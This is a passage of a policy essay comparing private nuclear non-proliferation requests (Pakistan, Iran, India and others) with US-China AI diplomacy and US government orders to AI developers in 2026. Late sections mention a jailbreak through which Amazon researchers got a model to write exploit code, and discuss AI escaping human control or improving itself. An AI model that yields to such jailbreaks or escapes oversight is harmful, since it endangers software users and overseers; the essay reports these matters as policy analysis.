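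Reagan needed Pakistan because American weapons passed through it to the Afghan fighters resisting Soviet occupation. CIA analysts judged in 1985 that if Washington cut its aid to Pakistan, Zia would reduce his help in Afghanistan and speed up the nuclear work. Senior officials saw a choice between accepting Pakistan's nuclear activities and ending the security relationship, and thought either would be a serious defeat. Zia could presumably guess that they would accept the nuclear activities. The National Security Archive (2013) concluded that the White House again put the Afghan war first in 1987, when American authorities arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, for illegal nuclear purchasing.

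The Express Tribune (2015), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the documents revealed a broken promise. The 1984 letters alone cannot show this, because they contain only an assurance, which Zia then does not mention. But the American press reported in 1986 that Pakistan had enriched uranium to over 90%, and there is little doubt that Zia broke the promise.

The American threat to cut off aid to Pakistan became believable after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Under American law, aid could continue only if the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to do so, and most of the aid stopped. By then Pakistan could probably already build a bomb.

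### The same limit in Iran, with inspectors

In an interim deal in November 2013, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 5%. The United States had made the request through Oman, whose ruler, Sultan Qaboos, was on good terms with both governments. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Muscat in July 2012, and William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior delegation there in March 2013. The Americans indicated that they could consider some enrichment in Iran, which Iran had demanded for years, if Iran limited it and let inspectors check. The talks moved faster after Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned for better relations with the West, became president in August. They stayed secret until the two sides reached the deal.

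Under that deal Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted or converted its 20% uranium, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) daily access to its enrichment plants. In return it received about $7 billion in relief from sanctions that had severely cut its oil exports. Reagan had also asked Zia for a 5% limit, but he had not asked for inspectors and had sent the missiles anyway. The fuller 2015 agreement with Iran lowered the limit to 3.67%, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying.

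Barack Obama's successor, Donald Trump, withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after which Iran kept inspectors out of them. By February 2026 the IAEA could not verify the whereabouts of more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Infobae's *El régimen iraní aceptó no almacenar uranio enriquecido* (2026).

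Oman was mediating again that month, this time openly. Reporters watched Iranian and American convoys take turns visiting a palace near Muscat's airport, and the Omani government then acknowledged the talks, according to Newsmax's *Oman Mediates Indirect US-Iran Talks Over Tehran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Three weeks later Oman's foreign minister announced that Iran had agreed not to stockpile any enriched uranium. Trump told reporters the same day that he would accept no enrichment at all, even for civilian use. In 2013 American negotiators had been able to explore allowing some enrichment in private, before anyone had to defend the concession.

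The United States and Iran later went to war. Their first shuttle talks in months raised hopes of progress in September, according to Oman Observer's *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). On 3 November, a senior Iranian official said the two sides were still far from a deal to end the war, according to Oman Observer's *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite diplomatic push, Iranian official says* (2026).

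### The photograph shown in Delhi

Late in 1995, American satellites photographed unusual activity at Pokhran, the desert site of India's only nuclear test, in 1974. On 10 December the State Department cabled instructions for a démarche expressing "grave concerns" (Burr 2013). The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, was in Washington. He returned to Delhi with permission to show one photograph to A. N. Varma, the prime minister's principal secretary, according to remarks in Rediff by Strobe Talbott, a former deputy secretary of state. Wisner warned Varma that a test would "backfire". President Bill Clinton also telephoned Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, who said that India would act responsibly.

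The State Department avoided public statements, but The New York Times reported the preparations on 15 December. *India's Nuclear Journey*, from Live History India, places the article before Wisner's meeting, while he was still travelling, but Burr's account implies that the meeting came first. Either way, the request stayed private for five days at most.

India did not test, but it isn't clear that Wisner's visit was the reason. Analysts in Washington found the images "as clear as mud". State Department officials wrote in *Additional Testimony and Q's and A's for Congressional Briefing* (1995) that they did not believe Rao had decided to test. The following month a State Department analyst suggested that Rao would typically let his scientists prepare without authorising them to go ahead, and Burr thinks he did that. According to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, American officials also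 thought Rao feared sanctions, worried about the coming election and wanted to be remembered for his economic reforms. The photograph may have persuaded him not to test if he was undecided, but if he never meant to test, Washington disclosed useful information without preventing a test.

Indian officials had asked Wisner why the United States expected a test, and he answered by showing them what American analysts looked for. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, describes how they used this knowledge in 1998, after a new government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered tests:

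- Crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn.
- They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and the cables under sand and plants.
- Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, and wore military fatigues at the site to look like maintenance staff.
- Indian diplomats told their American counterparts that there would be no surprise tests.
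- At a missile range on the opposite side of the country, staff made a minor test look like a major one to draw the satellites away.

On 11 May India set off three devices, which took Washington completely by surprise. Pakistan tested its own bombs on 28 May.

The photograph was only part of the reason. India had also learned from earlier episodes, and information about the satellites was available in newspapers. Clark cites reports that the satellites were hardly monitoring Pokhran at the time, but Burr writes that they took pictures that could have given a warning and nobody analysed them in time. American weapons scientists also doubted India's technical ability and thought Indian scientists would be reluctant to risk a failed test. The deception mattered less if nobody was looking carefully. Clark still thinks the analysts should have relied less on satellite images once India knew how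 they used them.

A government deciding whether to show evidence has to weigh the chance of stopping this test against the chance of detecting a later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing a photograph raises the chance of stopping a test from 50% to 80% but lowers the chance of detecting a later attempt from 90% to 50%. If a later attempt is 60% likely, the risk of an undetected one rises from 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The government gains 30 percentage points now and loses 24 later, which may be a fair trade. But if the recipient was already 70% likely to call off the test, the gain is only 10 points, and the government would do better to withhold the photograph.

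A government loses less by revealing an intelligence source that has no further use. Chang had already left Taiwan when American officials confronted its government, so learning about him didn't help the Taiwanese hide anything from him. Satellites have to watch the same sites for years, so revealing what they have seen can help a country hide later work. When South African engineers returned to their Kalahari site in the late 1980s, they put up a building over one of the shafts.

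### Why some requests worked

| | Who asked | For what | Leverage | How long private | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1963 | President Kennedy | Two inspections a year at Dimona | American support | Decades, for the letters | Allowed annual visits; built weapons |
| South Africa, 1977 | Moscow, through Washington and its allies | No test | Diplomatic ties; nuclear trade | Days | Dropped the test; built weapons |
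| Taiwan, 1976–88 | US officials | No reprocessing; later, closure of the reactor | Arms, fuel and protection | About two months in 1988 | Promised, resumed, then closed it |
| Pakistan, 1984 | President Reagan | No enrichment above 5% | Aid he was reluctant to cut | About six weeks | Gave assurances; broke the limit |
| India, 1995 | US ambassador and President Clinton | No test | Sanctions | Five days at most | Deferred; tested in 1998 |
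| Iran, 2012–13 | US officials, through Oman | Limited enrichment with inspections | Sanctions and relief from them | About 16 months | Complied until after the US withdrawal |

Taiwan's dependence on the United States explains its decision well, but Pakistan also depended heavily on the United States and did not give in. Reagan depended on Pakistan too. In the earlier inequality, the recipient's dependence increases s, the size of the penalty, while the asker's needs reduce p, the chance of the asker imposing it. If the recipient in the private example were twice as dependent, s would rise from 20 to 40. But if the asker needed the recipient so badly that p fell from 0.4 to 0.15, the gain from complying would be 4 + 0.15 × 40 = 10, less than the loss of 11.6, and the recipient would refuse.

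Reagan's priority was the Afghan war. Kennedy's position was less extreme, but he faced an election in 1964 and domestic pressure to move his policy closer to what Israel wanted. Washington had fewer such reasons to be lenient with Taiwan in 1988. By then it had diplomatic relations with Beijing, which did not want a nuclear-armed Taiwan.

Good intelligence helped, but it could not make up for an empty threat. American officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's programme and still kept supplying missiles. At Dimona, American inspectors could not detect the violations, so even a determined president could not have punished Israel for them. The requests to Taiwan in 1988 and Iran in 2013 combined evidence, or the means to get it, with a consequence the recipient took seriously.

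Giving recipients a way to save face seems to explain less about why some yielded and others didn't, because nearly all of them could have yielded without admitting it. Among those that yielded, Rao had never announced a test, so he didn't have to cancel one, South Africa could deny that its site was for nuclear tests, and Iran could point out that it was still enriching uranium. Among those that didn't, Israel could call the inspections "visits", and Zia could insist that he had never wanted a bomb.

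The size of the request explains more about the outcomes. South Africa and India each put off a test but kept the ability to build weapons. Only Taiwan gave up its route to a bomb altogether, and that took Washington twelve years. The request to Iran fell in between, since Iran kept its centrifuges but accepted limits on their use.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has done the most systematic work on whether American pressure prevents countries from getting nuclear weapons. In a roundtable on his book *Stopping the Bomb*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss the finding that American sanctions on nuclear programmes that had already begun succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, or about 14%. Sanctions on South Africa and Pakistan in the 1970s were among the failures.

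Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that imposed sanctions have a low success rate partly because the threat of sanctions works. From the late 1970s, after the US Congress had passed laws requiring sanctions, governments had good reason to expect them, and those with much to lose mostly decided not to start a nuclear programme. Those that started one anyway mainly had little to lose, so sanctions had little effect on them.

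The difference can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 40 governments want a bomb, and 30 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 27 of the 30. The other three go ahead because they doubt that Washington will act, and the ten independent governments go ahead because they don't care about the threat. Washington imposes sanctions on all 13, and only two give up, both of them dependent on the United States. The sanctions have succeeded in 2 of 13 cases, or 15%, but the threat and the sanctions together have stopped 29 of the 40 governments, or almost three-quarters.

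Miller tested the argument statistically on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measured each country's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed there. He also compiled a list of sanctions episodes and studied individual programmes in detail. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) found that dependent states became less likely to seek nuclear weapons once the threat was in place. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

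On this theory, sanctions can still stop an existing programme if the government underestimated them when it began. Taiwan had started before the American sanctions laws of the 1970s and had not expected to be penalised for it. Iran expected American sanctions but later faced much broader international ones. In 1995 India depended little on Washington, and an American official wrote that if Rao had already decided to test, stopping him would take concerted pressure from all the major states.

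The NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could also have reduced the number of new programmes. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the group in the middle of that decade to restrict sales. Miller's results held when he took account of which countries had joined the NPT. But Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, pointed out that the treaty may have changed behaviour even among countries that stayed out. An effect that began in 1970 would be hard to separate statistically from one that began in 1976. Andrew Coe thought Miller had also neglected the Soviet Union, which was restraining its own allies.

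Miller argued that inducements work less well than sanctions. Coe replied that Pakistan had expected its rewards whether or not it stopped its nuclear programme, so nobody had really tested an inducement there. This seems right about 1985, when Zia had ignored Washington's request and Washington still sent the Sidewinder missiles it might have offered in return for compliance.

The opposite mistake is to punish a government that complies. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller listed cases in which Washington had done this. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes in the 1990s but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme that year, and in 2011 Washington backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow him. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. Miller suggested involving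 Congress in such deals early and giving the other government prompt benefits that it can use. Involving Congress is harder when a deal is private, and the next president can easily drop a promise that few legislators know about.

### The requests nobody knows about

Miller could also study governments that were not sanctioned, because the threat of sanctions in American law applied to every government, and he could estimate how much each had to lose. Nobody can do the same for confidential requests, because there is no list of the governments that received them.

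Successful requests are especially hard to find. A government that privately agrees not to start a programme leaves no test site to photograph and has little reason to mention the conversation afterwards. The government that made the request may also keep it secret so that it can use the same channel again. Historians can look for programmes that stopped without explanation, but governments also cancel projects because they are expensive or don't work.

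Refusals can also stay secret. If the recipient secretly continues its programme, the requesting government may say nothing, either to protect its sources or because it needs the recipient for something else. Washington kept quiet about Israel's programme because silence suited both governments. A refusal usually becomes known when the recipient tests a weapon or the requesting government loses patience, so the record probably overrepresents dramatic failures. It may also overrepresent requests that a newspaper happened to discover.

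The records are incomplete even for the known cases. The State Department withheld more than 20 documents when it released the file on India, and sent another 29 to other agencies for review. Americans made the original request in five of the six cases, and most of the surviving detail comes from American archives, which tend to be more open than Soviet or Pakistani ones.

Four of the six recipients held back at least for a while, but this doesn't show how often such requests succeed, because others may never have been disclosed. If there were six undisclosed requests, for example, anywhere from four to ten of the twelve could have succeeded.

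## Washington, Beijing and third parties on AI, 2023 to 2026

China wants American chips but does not rely on the United States for aid or protection, so Washington has much less leverage over it than it had over Taiwan. Since 2023 the two governments have discussed AI accidents, human control of weapons and an emergency line. No published account of these talks shows either government asking the other to slow the training of new models.

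### Geneva, Woodside and Lima

Unofficial contacts came first. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, met Chinese experts in Geneva, including some from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation best known for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings, where participants discussed the risks of AI and possible technical cooperation. American, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings, which the Financial Times made public in January 2024.

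Official talks grew out of a summit in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, came away thinking that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted that AI required some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. He described this impression to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published in May 2026.

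The two delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and wanted to talk about AI escaping human control. The Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes the failure partly to who attended. The United States had sent technical experts, who could not offer to change export policy, while China had sent foreign-policy experts, who wanted the controls lifted and could not say much about runaway AI.

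Sullivan's explanation was that the Chinese "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Beijing also had a reason to wait, because the American election was only months away.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Peru in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording was narrower and still allowed AI in early warning, for example. Neither government was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so both gave up very little by agreeing. The agreement was also symmetrical, an exception to Schelling's rule that narrow measures tend to favour one side. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but its officials did not seem interested.

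### Three summits in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alarmed the American and Chinese governments. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials privately discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Their discussions stayed private for a few weeks at most. A senior American official told reporters before the trip that the White House wanted such a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

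The leaders agreed on the channel only in September, when Xi visited Washington. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held preparatory talks in New York on 20 September. Their teams discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on the channel, but it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

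A few days earlier, the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *트럼프·시진핑, 정상회담서 AI·관세 의제⋯만찬에 빅테크 거물들 집결*, had expected the leaders to discuss the pace of AI development too. The published results of the summit do not mention the subject, but this is only weak evidence that nobody raised it, because a leader whose request for a slowdown was refused would have had little reason to announce it.

On 10 November Bessent said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but nothing in this programme would delay a training run.

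Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the more general version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. For September, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements together. The versions differ in small ways:

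| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| September: talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| September: emergency line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | Humans involved in any military decision; no autonomy for major military actions | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |

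"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it. The difference matters little here, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement to limit "superintelligence", which researchers use to mean AI far more capable than people.

The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Pete Hegseth,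 the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the summit, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

Neither government has publicly agreed to slow AI development. Trump came closest after Shenzhen, when he said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and moderate safety rules don't necessarily limit the pace of training.

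American officials believe they are winning the AI race but fear losing it. In September Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described Washington's reasoning as that of a winner-takes-all race. The leading American companies are trying to build AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to succeed might use it to build even better AI, so a small lead would keep growing.

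Bessent gives a more defensive reason, saying that dangerous Chinese models are already behind cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay ahead. This is a good reason to keep studying attacks and repairing software, but a weaker one for training the next frontier model as fast as possible, since that model may give attackers new tools once others copy or steal it.

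In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training new models on the answers of existing ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If American officials are right, American companies' lead is easier to erode than it looks, and a slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

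Chinese officials suspect that limits are a way to contain their country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made himself easy for them to criticize in September by calling, in the same essay, for a global slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its article *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reported that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

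China's leaders may see less to gain from an agreement to limit frontier AI. Sullivan thought they regarded loss of control over AI as an abstract risk because they were more interested in using AI in factories and other industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that they chose this focus. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was behind because its labs lacked computing power, and that some lab leaders had said they might never catch up.

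If Remler's explanation is right, a training cap would be harder to negotiate, because a government that wants to build frontier models but cannot will see a cap as a way to keep it behind. A government that does not want to build frontier models would give up little by accepting a cap, but Washington would then be the only side making a real sacrifice. American officials already believe that China won excessive concessions in earlier agreements by presenting itself as the weaker party. The 1970 proposals to ban multiple warheads ran into a similar problem.

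Some of this has changed since 2024. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on managing the security risks of AI. Chinese and American experts who measure the same dangers can at least discuss what a limit should prevent.

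### Chips as an obstacle

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips as well as to chipmaking machines like ASML's. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy, and they need licences for it. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

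China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China has leverage of its own because American manufacturers need its rare earths and other critical minerals, but using that leverage would endanger the two countries' trade truce.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power. In the earlier inequality, China's gain from complying is b + (p − r)·s, the inducement plus the penalty it expects to avoid. If Washington will keep the controls whatever China does, b is zero because there is no inducement, and the second term is zero because complying avoids no penalty. China would then gain nothing by accepting a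 request, however large the penalty.

Trading chips for restraint would solve this, but Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. His position is understandable, because China could use the chips to train the models that worry Washington, and it could resume a training run much more easily than Washington could take the chips back. Chinese officials would have doubts too, because Trump might be unable to keep a promise to relax controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter ones from January.

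The obvious remaining offer is restraint by American companies. It would have to be substantial, because Chinese developers could reasonably ask why they should stop while their competitors are ahead.

### When restraint would serve both

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival would therefore have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, particularly if it expected to lose the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the country that built it if its developers lost control. Even if they kept control, whoever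 commanded the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

From this they conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. A table with invented numbers, showing how one government values each outcome, makes this concrete:

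| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the government should hold back when

4p + 0 × (1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be at least two-thirds. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough.

The assumption of a decisive advantage also makes trust harder. If holding back alone means total defeat, its value might be −10 instead of 0, and the government would need to be 92% sure that its rival would hold back too. If a race were also a disaster, worth −5, it would need to be 83% sure. Katzke and Futerman are right that a more dangerous race is a reason to avoid it, but each side still needs to be very confident in the other.

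They propose to provide that confidence through verification. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. That distinction is doubtful for the companies that now lead the field, because they train general-purpose models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, and then sell those models. Inspectors might recognise an exceptionally large training run, but they would have more trouble telling a forbidden project from a commercial product.

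Their argument also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If Xi still regards superintelligence as distant, he will see little benefit in mutual restraint and may see an American proposal as an attempt to stop China's ordinary development. The shock over Mythos probably brought the two governments closer on cyberattacks, but that does not yet mean they agree about superintelligence.

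### What diplomatic reassurance can do

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses a rival's fear rather than its development programme. It uses "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if powerful AI made that easy, so American companies could continue training at full speed. The aim is to make China or Russia less likely to start a war to stop them.

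Patell and Guest see four uses for diplomacy, official or unofficial:

- Consistent statements over time give a rival some evidence about American intentions.
- Officials can point to shared gains, such as progress against disease.
- Regular contact provides the relationships through which governments can negotiate stronger commitments.
- American officials can learn whether the rival believes them, and whether it is considering an attack.

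Patell and Guest call private assurances a standard example of "cheap talk", because a government gives up nothing by making one. Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis suggests a less pessimistic view. But Patell and Guest identify two problems that leaders faced less during that crisis. First, a government that gains overwhelming power no longer has to fear the consequences of breaking its word, so the relationship that made its private promise credible may lose its value. Second, the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office before their government gains that power.

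Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not reassure rivals, because a government that secretly planned to dominate them would also make that sacrifice to keep them calm until it was ready. Patell and Guest therefore want several measures at once, including some that don't yet exist, such as technical guarantees that an AI system would refuse to help attack another country. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure that such dominance is possible, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

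A training cap would avoid part of the problem by postponing the shift in power, so a rival could judge American conduct now instead of guessing how a much stronger America would behave later. But the rival would need to see that conduct, and it could not do so through a private assurance that a company had delayed a training run.

### Who else could carry a request

Unlike the former officials who usually attend unofficial dialogues, staff from AI companies can take a proposal directly to the people who schedule training runs. But their Chinese counterparts may mistake an engineer's private suggestion for a message from Washington, which would then have to disown or explain it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power.

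Scientists have been bolder than officials. In March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and jointly proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The proposal was public and did not commit any government or company, but it gave officials a specific limit to discuss.

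Smaller countries have mostly worked in public too. Before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. The United States and China did not endorse the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Norway and Finland led the initiative, and Germany, Canada and Ireland supported it. These governments can set rules for their own markets, but few frontier developers train their models in them.

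Britain did not join the other countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered instead to be an "honest broker" who would draw up one set of global standards, LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. Darren Jones, a former minister, thought Burnham should have joined, and suggested that Britain was staying close to Washington partly to protect its AI Security Institute's special access to American models. That access makes Britain better informed than most possible intermediaries but also less neutral, and Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a British envoy was speaking for Washington.

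On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four principles as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, but he did not propose a limit on training. He also thought waiting until the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

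Two days before, Burnham had spoken privately to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. His office disclosed the conversations itself, saying he had asked what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do. It described no request for a delay and did not publish the answers. British officials have also threatened to legislate if developers do not give them full visibility of new models. That threat gives them leverage to demand openness, but hardly enough to stop a training run in America.

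Burnham's plan also runs against American policy. In September Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that his administration had already decided to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. American priorities for the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December include less regulation and more innovation in AI, according to *G20* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute intends to publish its proposed standards before the summit.

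American officials had expected Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year in Miami. In early December Trump said only that China would be represented in some way, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. Britain could still carry a request between Washington and Beijing, as Oman did between Washington and Tehran. But Oman was working with two governments that each wanted something the other could give and were both willing to explore a proposal. Washington opposes Burnham's set of principles in its present form, and he has no known mandate from either side to discuss a slowdown.

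## The US government's requests to AI developers in 2026

A US cabinet secretary can speak directly to the chief executive of an American AI company, so the government doesn't need an intermediary. In 2026, officials privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic several times to withhold something. In June, they also gave Anthropic one order that it could not lawfully refuse.

### Who could use Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in early April, it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Its Project Glasswing programme let about 50 organisations use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic then planned to add about 70 more. The White House told the company that it opposed the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on reports in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg.

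Officials gave two reasons. The first was the risk of misuse. They had some grounds for this concern, since a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own work. This had little to do with danger. The government was a customer, with the NSA already using Mythos, and it wanted good service.

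An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding organisations, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

Anthropic and the government needed each other, much as Reagan and Zia had. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, after Amodei refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The White House was now considering an executive action that would let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the label, because agencies wanted Mythos.

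It isn't clear whether Anthropic gave way to the officials. Pickaxe, a software vendor's blog, put the number of organisations with access at roughly 150. This is weak evidence, but if the figure is right, Anthropic expanded access beyond the plan officials had opposed, with or without their agreement. The dispute mattered much less after 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The company gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

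### The order of 12 June

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad because sharing technology with a foreigner on American soil could count as an export, as in the cryptographers' dispute of 1977. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

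The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described the evidence only orally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

The source turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if officials applied this standard to the whole industry, they would stop nearly all new releases.

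Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, and outsiders can't compare its account with the government's reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic announced the order the same day, and could hardly have kept it quiet after withdrawing a product that, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

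On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days.

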